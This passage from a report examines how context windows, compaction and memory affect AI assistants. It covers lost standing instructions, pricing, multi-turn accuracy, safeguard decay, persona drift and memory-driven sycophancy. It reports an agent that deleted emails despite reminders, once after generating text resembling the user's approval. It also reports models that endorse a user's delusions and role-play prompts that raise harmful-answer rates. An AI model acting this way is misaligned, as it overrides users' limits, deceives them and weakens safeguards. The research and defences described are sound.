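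For users of leading coding agents, the real sessions are the better guide, and the 17% figure is far too pessimistic. The most relevant finding from those sessions is that compaction lost over a third of instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, which include instructions like "delete nothing until I confirm". But the sample was small, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better summaries.

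### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Asking for better summaries helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every lasting instruction from the user. In ordinary chats, the hardest of their three settings, retention rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

Keeping lasting instructions in a separate list worked much better. In the researchers' design, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and checks whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model adds the instruction to a list that the summariser never handles, and the software appends this list to every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of history. The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b choose between two actions, one of which followed the instruction.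 It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

The list was least reliable for instructions about what the agent may do, of which it captured 88%. Yue's instruction was of this type. When somebody has already identified the rule, the software can copy it word for word after each compaction, as Chen did. This added about 47 tokens per compaction and returned violations to zero in all seven models. In a test with three models, the agents still carried out 99% of permitted requests, so the rule did not make them overcautious.

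Users can do something similar by hand. According to Tom's Hardware, the contents of OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file survive compaction, and Yue's agent saved its new rule in this kind of place after the event. The UK AISI's software can warn a model to save important content to memory before compaction begins. An instruction that exists only in the chat has a better chance of surviving if the user repeats it later, although in Wang and colleagues' tests the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

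In 13 sessions, the agent deleted messages even after a reminder, so having an instruction plainly in the model's context does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In one of these sessions, the agent generated a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually removed eight messages. The tool in this experiment carried out every request immediately. If it had waited for the user to click, it would have blocked these deletions regardless of what the context contained.

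## Why companies extended context and memory

Companies extended context, memory and compaction even though long prompts are expensive, memory can bring irrelevant facts into unrelated tasks, and compaction drops instructions. They have mostly said that this made their products more useful, which is true but doesn't explain the timing or the order. Their prices, defaults and product choices suggest four more specific causes: agents took on tasks too long for the context window, vendors competed on length and later on price, memory made customers less likely to leave, and costs fell. Each cause affected some of these techniques much more than others.

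### Tasks that outgrew the window

Coding agents had the clearest need for more context. In November 2025, OpenAI said compaction let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max complete tasks that would previously have failed because they exceeded the context window, such as complex refactors. It also reported runs of more than 24 hours, which could overflow any context window on the market. A model generating 50 tokens per second for half of a 24-hour run would write about 2.2 million tokens, not counting the text its tools return.

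Customers had run into the context limit too. In March 2026, a user quoted by Anthropic said that Claude Code could use more than 100,000 tokens on searches alone before compaction began. Then, the user said, "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles."

Some tasks, such as debugging, can require a continuous history. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR does not count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many workers could each search a part. A company could likewise split a document search, but not the debugging, among many small requests.

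METR's measure of task length is called the time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

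GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November, using a new test set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

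The horizon grew more than tenfold in 13 months while the context windows of leading models stayed at about a million tokens, so larger windows cannot explain the growth. Better models account for much of it, and compaction and written notes let the models keep working once a window was full.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, so a week of human work may take an agent much less than a week, and OpenAI's 24-hour runs may correspond to more than 24 hours of human work, or to less. The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily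 with length. All the growth since GPT-5 has been in the range above 30 minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam doubts that such figures describe ordinary work. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. If Naam is right, most of the work that people can safely hand to an agent would fit into a much smaller context window.

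METR explains that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. This difference accounts for part of the gap. An agent without this background is like a new employee. Companies that want agents to do more real work therefore have a reason to extend memory as well as the context window.

Long runs are also partly a result of compaction, since many of them would have failed without it, so demand for them can't fully explain why OpenAI developed it. OpenAI had other reasons to support long tasks. It called sustained work over long periods "a foundational capability" on the way to more general AI, and many of its own staff were users. By its account, 95% of its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, every week, and they submitted about 70% more code changes than before they adopted it. Those figures cover Codex as a whole,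 so they don't show what compaction contributed.

Coding was probably the first field to hit the limit because software can check whether code works, so companies can train models on it by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to such training. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the results useful.

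Context windows reached a million tokens in early 2024, well before agents could work for hours, so long agent runs can't explain their early growth.

### Competition on length, then on price

Within seven months in 2023, Anthropic introduced a context window of 100,000 tokens, OpenAI introduced one of 128,000, and Anthropic followed within weeks with one of 200,000, which it called "industry-leading" and "an industry first". Anthropic reserved the full window in its chat application for paying subscribers, which suggests that it also saw length as a way to sell subscriptions.

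Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that users had asked for larger windows and more accurate work with long documents. This is credible. When Anthropic launched the 100,000-token window, it listed six uses. Five involved documents, and the sixth was loading a whole codebase. It mentioned long conversations in only half a sentence. It also said that for complex questions, a long window would probably work better than the usual alternative, in which software searches a collection and shows the model only the best matches.

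Demand and competition are hard to separate, because companies compete by offering what customers ask for. Recall, a model's ability to find information in its context, provides a partial test. Someone with a question about a 500-page filing gets little use from a large window if the model can't find the right page. Anthropic did report 30% fewer incorrect answers with Claude 2.1, but companies still sold larger windows before recall had caught up, as Anthropic did with its first million-token windows and Meta did with its ten-million-token one. This pattern fits competition over the advertised number, because buyers can compare window sizes at a glance but have to test recall.

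In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also reached about a million tokens. Their windows then largely stopped growing, and companies began to compete on the price of long prompts. When Anthropic dropped its long-prompt surcharge in March 2026, OpenAI still charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google still did so for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. Above that threshold, Google charged $4 instead of $2 per million input tokens and $18 instead of $12 per million output tokens.

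Anthropic did not thereby become the cheapest seller of long prompts:

| Model, March 2026 | Surcharge on long prompts | Input price of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | $2.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | $4.50 |

Even with its surcharge, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than Anthropic's stronger model. But Anthropic's price was simpler to advertise, and its customers no longer had to track when they would cross the threshold for a higher rate. Anthropic also included the million-token window in Claude Code for several subscription plans whose users had previously paid extra for it.

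Google followed with its next-generation flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, which Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists at one rate for any prompt length. According to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), its introductory price of $2 per million input tokens rose on 1 December to $4, the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI kept its surcharge on long prompts for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It launched GPT-6 Astra at Anthropic's basic rate for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Competition evidently influenced prices, but it did not force every company to sell long prompts at the standard rate.

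Anthropic may have had a simpler motive for a flat per-token rate. At such a rate, a 900,000-token prompt brings in a hundred times as much as one of 9,000 tokens, so a surcharge on long prompts could lose more revenue by deterring customers than it raised. Subscribers, however, pay a fixed fee, so every extra token they use is an expense for Anthropic. This would explain why Anthropic was slower to include long windows in its subscriptions than to sell them to developers.

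Surcharges also affect how much history developers keep in a prompt. Morph advises developers to keep prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro below 200,000 tokens, if necessary by summarising. Trimming a prompt from 210,000 tokens to 195,000 cuts its input price from $0.84 to $0.39. Developers who summarise to stay under the limit lose some detail, even though four fifths of the context window is still unused.

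### Memory and the cost of leaving

In February 2024, OpenAI's first stated reason for memory was modest: users would no longer have to repeat information. Its claims were broader on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT gained access to all past chats. OpenAI's announcement that day said, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life".

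None of these statements mentions keeping customers. But if an assistant improves with use, it also becomes harder to leave, because a rival starts without what it has learned about the user. Suppose another assistant would save a user ten minutes a week, but she would need three hours to teach it what ChatGPT has already picked up. She would take 18 weeks to make up that time. If she could copy most of the information and needed only half an hour for corrections, she would take three weeks.

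Losing saved context matters more because chat assistants are otherwise easy to switch between. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says that Claude is easy to learn and that the main challenge is moving saved context.

Anthropic built a tool for moving stored memory from another assistant to Claude. It relies on a prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 1 March. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, which prints what it has stored, and then pastes the result into Claude. The prompt requests personal details, projects, preferred tools, past corrections and standing instructions of the form "always do X" or "never do Y", with nothing summarised or left out. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* adds that Claude's memory is free on all plans, so people could bring their information without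 paying.

ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants, quotes Anthropic's pitch to people who had spent months teaching another AI how they work: "That context shouldn't disappear because you want to try something new". Anthropic presumably built and advertised a tool for transferring that context because it believed that the prospect of losing memories kept people from switching. It also had a reason to favor portability, since it was trying to win users from a larger rival. Once those users switch, Claude gradually becomes harder to leave for the same reason.

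The tool shows that the barrier to switching was fairly low, at least for information that the old assistant will print. It does not transfer whole conversations, and it can miss anything that ChatGPT uses but leaves out of its answer. Still, OpenAI did not stop its model from printing memories for export, so if it wanted memory to keep users from leaving, it was not doing everything it could.

Memory also didn't keep users who had other reasons to leave. Engadget mentions users who had soured on OpenAI over its deal with the US Department of Defense, and Tom's Guide refers to a "QuitGPT" movement. Neither reports how many people left, so neither shows how much memory discouraged leaving.

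The best evidence would be a comparison of retention rates between customers who have memory and those who don't. OpenAI was in a good position to make one, because in February 2024 it gave memory to a small portion of users "to learn how useful it is". It announced no retention figures from that test or from later releases.

Convenience is a serious alternative explanation. OpenAI's examples include a teacher who always plans 50-minute lessons for 25 pupils and a café owner who wants help with social media posts. Memory saves such users time every week, and they would want it even if they could transfer their memories perfectly to any other assistant. OpenAI also gave the 2025 upgrade to paying customers first, so memory gave people a reason to subscribe as well as to stay.

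The same stored information serves both convenience and retention, so a company doesn't have to choose between them. Convenience is enough to explain why OpenAI offered memory and why people use it. Retention better explains why Altman described a lifelong relationship, since most of the convenience comes from a few current facts. Retention is probably the stronger commercial motive, but the evidence is executives' remarks and a competitor's behaviour, not user data.

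### Falling costs

Companies could afford persistence once computing became cheaper, but the lower cost gave them no reason to want it. The recent price cuts are large for the work that persistence requires. Between GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI cut its input price by 20%, from $10 to $8 per million tokens. It cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $1 to $0.40, according to TrustList's rates for the newer model. With the surcharge for long prompts, rereading 900,000 cached tokens now costs $0.72 instead of $1.80.

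OpenAI's prices don't show how much the models cost to run, because the company may have accepted a smaller margin. But OpenAI does present the new models as more efficient, promising in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they give better results with fewer output tokens, so customers can do more within their usage limits.

Lower costs were not enough to make companies extend context windows, or the windows would have kept growing in 2026. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at about the million tokens they had reached in 2025, and Google's window was smaller than in 2024. Memory followed costs more closely, since OpenAI gave free users the full system only after it became cheaper to run. But free users had been able to use saved memories since 2024, so the lower cost only changed how much memory they got.

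Compaction is the exception, because saving money is itself a reason to do it. An agent on GPT-6.2 Astra that makes 100 requests with 900,000 cached tokens each costs $72 in cache reads alone. With 250,000 tokens per request, below the surcharge threshold, the cache reads cost $10. A developer who could keep the whole history may therefore still prefer to summarise it. This reason for compaction weakens as cached text becomes cheaper.

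### Why Microsoft lifted a cap that few users reached

Microsoft's session cap is a good test of these explanations because the company gave a reason to keep it, writing that most users needed no more than five turns. In the same post, Microsoft promised to explore raising the cap, and it began raising it four days later.

Counting users instead of sessions resolves part of the puzzle. Suppose that only 5% of sessions need more than five turns and that a person has 20 sessions a month. If the sessions are independent, her chance of hitting a five-turn cap at least once that month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Long sessions probably cluster among certain people, so fewer people would hit the cap, but those who did would hit it often.

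The statistic also came from a product Microsoft designed for search, where finding an answer ends the session. Microsoft told Fortune (2023) that it had not "entirely" envisioned the long conversations testers were having, and Search Engine Land also reports that the company had not anticipated extended chatting. A user who is revising a program or talking for amusement may have no single answer to find, so figures about search are weak evidence of what she wants.

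Serving this minority was not cheap, either. If the software resends the whole conversation at each turn, with 20 tokens per message and 100 per reply, the model processes 1,300 tokens of input over five turns and 52,800 over 30. If one session in 20 ran to 30 turns and the rest to five, the long sessions would account for about two thirds of all input. Lower costs alone would not have led Microsoft to take on that expense, and most tasks still fit within five turns. Removing the cap also could not build up any memory of the user, since each session still started from nothing.

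Microsoft more likely relaxed its chat limit because it did not want to disappoint its most active users while ChatGPT, which had no such cap, was a free alternative. The company said it was responding to users who wanted longer chats. It did not mention ChatGPT, so the part about competition is an inference.

The same reasoning applies to large context windows. A vendor that wants a customer has to build a window that fits the customer's longest document, such as a contract, even if most requests are short.

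### Documents, companionship and coding

Working with long documents requires a large window within a single session. Five of the nine customers quoted in Anthropic's March 2026 announcement described material that is large from the start, such as a 400-page deposition, hundreds of scientific papers or five drafts of a 100-page partnership agreement. Only two were clearly describing history that builds up as an agent works. Anthropic selected these quotations for advertising, but they suggest that document work was still a major reason to buy a large window three years after the first large windows appeared. A lawyer doing this work has little use for memory across sessions, and may not want facts from one client's case to appear in another's.

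Someone who uses an assistant for companionship produces little text each day but does so over a long time. At 120 tokens per turn and 30 turns a day, they would produce 3,600 tokens daily and fill a million-token window in about nine months. By then, each new message would cost $5 to process at $5 per million tokens without caching. Processing a profile of a few thousand tokens instead costs a cent or two, so memory is the only affordable way for an assistant to know someone over a lifetime, as Altman described.

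Coding agents can fill the context window in hours, mostly with text that won't be useful a month later. They need compaction to finish the task, and cross-session memory mainly for project notes.

| Change | Main cause | Next in importance | Little or no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser session caps, 2023 | Demand from a minority of heavy users | Competition with ChatGPT | Long agent tasks |
| Larger windows, 2023 to 2024 | Competition for customers with long documents | Cheaper computation, which made it possible | Long agent tasks |
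| Million-token windows at standard price, 2026 | Competition on price | Longer agent tasks | Customers' stored memories |
| Cross-session memory | Keeping customers, through a feature they find convenient | Lower costs, which decided when free users got the full version | Competition on window length |
| Compaction | Tasks longer than the window | Savings on long prompts | Customers' stored memories |

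The ranking is most certain for compaction, because OpenAI said it added compaction to deal with the context window's limit, and a run of several million tokens cannot continue without discarding some context. For million-token windows at standard price, the top two causes could easily be in the reverse order, because Anthropic advertised both the lack of a surcharge and not needing compaction, and agent developers were among the customers it was competing for.

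## How long conversations and memory change behaviour

A long history can change a model's replies in three ways that people often lump together. The model can become less accurate, failing at tasks it handles well in a new session. Its safeguards can weaken, so it gives harmful answers it would have refused at the start. Its character can also shift, either away from the even-tempered assistant its developer trained or towards agreeing with whatever the user believes. Microsoft's remark that Bing went wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions covered both confusion and changes of tone, which may need different explanations.

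Length is only one possible cause of changes in a model's behaviour over a long conversation. What the user writes may matter more than the number of turns, and people who hold very long conversations may differ from those who stop after three messages. The most informative experiments give the same model the same request after different histories.

### Accuracy when a task arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models normally receive as one complete instruction and cut each into pieces. One task asks how long a boy needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers one turn earlier will calculate three hours, and that wrong answer becomes part of the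 conversation history.

Fifteen models received the tasks in three forms:

1. The original instruction in one message.
2. All the pieces in one message, as a list.
3. One piece per turn, from a simulated user played by GPT-4o-mini.

When the models got all the pieces in one list, they scored 95% as well as with the original prompt, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. When they got one piece per turn, scores were 39% lower on average, even though the models could answer several times and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on database queries fell from 97% to 44%.

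Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each form. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user who supplied the same information in two chats could therefore get a correct program in one and a useless one in the other.

When the researchers split 31 tasks into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became much less reliable with two, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the drop. The models tended to answer before they had all the details, build on their own wrong answers, neglect the middle turns and write long replies full of assumptions. Someone who asks ten complete, unrelated questions in one chat should have less trouble.

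Wrong answers left in the history also lower scores. In a further test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received one piece per turn. It scored 77% when a final message repeated all the pieces, but 91% when it received the same list in a new session.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that models from GPT-5 onwards lost an average of 33% accuracy, and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The code is public on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, and other researchers have built on the method.

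Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied it to 750 questions that require several linked facts. They tested ten models, mostly open-weight but also OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Without access to documents, the models scored 17% lower when the question arrived in pieces. With a search system, the loss was 11.7% if the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. An incomplete question can therefore lead the software to the wrong documents before the model starts to answer. Repeating the earlier pieces at each turn almost closed the gap for some search methods. These losses are smaller than those Laban's team found, but the tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved.

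Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions and follow-ups that patients had asked. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second, and Claude Haiku's score had fallen 25 points by the third. But follow-ups may be harder questions, and patients who ask several may have more complicated problems.

Some models perform well in long conversations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether agents could base their answers on evidence from earlier in a conversation. It compared three states of the conversation, one of them after compaction, and GPT-5 used the evidence in all three for 76 of 100 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, stopped using the evidence for 26 questions as the history grew but used it again after compaction. Compaction can therefore make some information easier to find, even though it can also drop standing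 instructions.

### Safeguards after many messages

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful replies, such as training it to refuse certain requests and to direct people in danger to help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. The post followed reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, some of which led to lawsuits.

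The model's training doesn't change during a chat. The model probably continues the pattern of a long, intimate exchange, which makes its trained response to a warning sign less likely. OpenAI gave no failure rates and no comparison between short and long conversations with the same final message. Its observation also came partly from real use, where people in distress may write for much longer than others, so some of the difference could reflect who has long conversations and what they write about.

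A single message can also weaken safeguards. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open-weight models harmful questions, such as how opponents could disrupt a business. Asked directly, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When an instruction first told them to play a character likely to comply, such as an extremist, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. A long conversation can create a similar situation gradually.

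OpenAI later reported better results. According to The Decoder, the company said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, and that the model's share of acceptable replies about suicide had risen from 77% to 91%. Without a matching figure for short conversations, the 95% doesn't show whether the model was still less reliable in long conversations than in short ones.

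Agents pose a related problem, since they may be tested on much shorter tasks than they later perform. In 2026 OpenAI let staff use a model designed to work by itself for very long periods and observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. It did not attribute the behaviour solely to how long the model worked.

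### When earlier context makes a model safer

A question about medicine doses is ordinary by itself but alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that she wanted to die. A model that no longer has access to the earlier message can't recognise the danger. A session cap or a new chat may therefore remove context that helps protect the user, along with the problems that build up over a long conversation.

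OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and added "safety summaries", short factual notes that can carry those signs into later chats. A separate model writes the notes. They are separate from ordinary memory, and the software keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. These notes are probably the exception that lets OpenAI use earlier context even in an unpersonalised temporary chat.

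| OpenAI's test | Improvement in safe responses: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses: harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI designed these tests around cases in which the danger became clear only over time, so they show that a model can make good use of a long history, but not how often it does so in everyday use. OpenAI also left out the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The update combined new training with new notes, and the figures don't separate their effects.

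The extra caution apparently did little to worsen ordinary conversations, where users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about self-harm could affect later conversations.

### Drift away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues also measured character directly, using activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

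1. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, trickster or ghost.
2. They averaged the activations for each role, and separately for the model's normal answers.
3. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the normal answers. The result is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the assistant axis.
4. They measured where later replies fell along that direction.

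Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their normal position during coding and writing help but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All four subjects had the same limit on turns, so length alone can't account for the difference.

The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written. A conversation can still drift gradually, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

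| Messages that tended to cause drift | Messages that kept the model in character |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own nature | Small, clearly defined tasks |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Requests to edit a text |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

Roose's session with Bing only partly fits this pattern. Bing's strange replies followed questions about its hidden self, but they continued after he asked a practical question.

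Drift is sometimes harmless. Lu and colleagues started conversations with 2,750 role-playing messages and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models that were further from their normal assistant position after the first turn complied more often, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from that position, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

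The results could be serious in individual long conversations. A simulated user who believed that Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that her relatives were worried about her, and Qwen eventually replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

To reduce drift, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

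*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along that axis and *τ* is the minimum position. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the assistant, and if it is 6, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

Capping cut harmful replies to the role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores in mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. There is less evidence about its effect in long conversations. The researchers replayed a few with the same user messages, and the capped models stopped endorsing delusions and suggested contact with other people.

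Users can't directly change a model's activations, but ordinary requests can have a similar effect. In one test, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock tips. After several practical questions, it had returned to its normal position. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs, so in that conversation the additional turns strengthened the safeguards.

These experiments used only simulated users and three models, none of which was a leading model or used reasoning. The results are good evidence that content drives drift, but they don't show how far Claude or ChatGPT drifts in 2026.

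### What a memory profile does to advice

A model can remain calm and professional and still tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about the user makes it worse. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks and wrote an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person posting to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had made a mistake.

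Each model answered without context, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from them:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations, percentage points | Change with a memory profile, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
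| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The dilemmas were the same in every condition, so the result can't come from sycophantic users choosing longer chats. Length had some effect, since sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama when the researchers substituted unrelated conversations of the same length. But the condensed profile had a much larger effect on Gemini and Claude than the full conversations did, so length can't be the main cause for those two models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

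For political explanations, however, context brought the model's answers closer to the students' views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Even then, the shift was at most about half a point on a four-point scale.

### How notes turn a mistake into a fact

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full histories with three commercial memory systems that store short notes. They generated conversations in which a user held a mistaken but plausible belief, then asked a question that the belief would lead someone to get wrong. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's error. For GPT-5.2, the rates were:

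| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens, but they had a far greater effect than the full conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, with 1.6% for the full conversation and 40.2% for Mem0.

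The researchers attribute this to what the notes leave out. The assistant often corrects the user during the conversation, but a system that stores only facts about the user keeps the user's belief and drops the correction. Consistent with this explanation, making the assistant more critical in the original conversation had almost no effect with Mem0 but lowered the rate with Zep, which seems to store more of what the assistant said. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

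Notes can also improve answers. On moral questions where the user's belief was right and the model had been wrong, the added context led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time. The model apparently follows the note whether the user is right or wrong, so the effect on accuracy depends on the user's belief.

The researchers tried three changes to Mem0 on the moral questions. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy from 41% to 27%. Including the assistant's messages reduced it to 20%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced it to 13%. The summary also slightly improved recall of facts in a separate test. But it had no way to reconcile old summaries with new information, so it might work less well over months. In *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, a theoretical paper with no experiment, Inhar (2026) argues that every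 such update can change an agent's behaviour on requests it used to handle well, and recommends separate modules so that a change to one affects fewer requests.

### When a model should ignore a memory

Most earlier memory tests reward a model for finding a stored fact and using it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead includes cases in which the memory is irrelevant, out of date or contradicted by evidence. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers put a user's mistaken recollection before a factual question, such as being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the error in 52% of answers, up from 24% without the recollection, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. Because a short remark was enough to cause this, the effect comes from the content of the remark rather than the length of the conversation.

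*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 4 to 16 memories at a time. In 200 test cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on an unrelated request, as Willison's home town did in the picture of his dog. In another 200, a stored belief could bias an answer that should have been neutral. A further 100 required the model to use a memory.

| Model | Irrelevant memory intruded | Answer deferred to a stored belief | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
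|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday chats because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. In the first two columns, they also counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. If the replies were independent and equally likely to fail, GPT-5.2's 59% would correspond to about 26% per reply.

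The controls are more informative than the absolute figures. When the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases, intrusions fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Turning memory off also greatly reduced deference to the user's beliefs. But placing 150 of the questions at the end of longer conversations barely changed the failure rates, so the stored content mattered far more than the number of turns.

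Filtering memories before they reach the model can reduce intrusions and deference, but it also makes the model less likely to make full use of helpful memories. The researchers tested a filter that passed on only memories worded similarly enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average intrusions fell from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%, but failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% of cases. Using a second model to choose the relevant memories gave a better trade-off for intrusions, which fell to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Deference barely changed, probably because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is relevant to a question on that subject.

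## Whether an assistant can accumulate hostility

If a few stored words can make a model agree with a user's mistake, a record of insults or unfair treatment might turn it against people. Bing Chat's hostile replies in 2023 looked like an early example. The possibility supports an argument for resets that has nothing to do with accuracy or cost:

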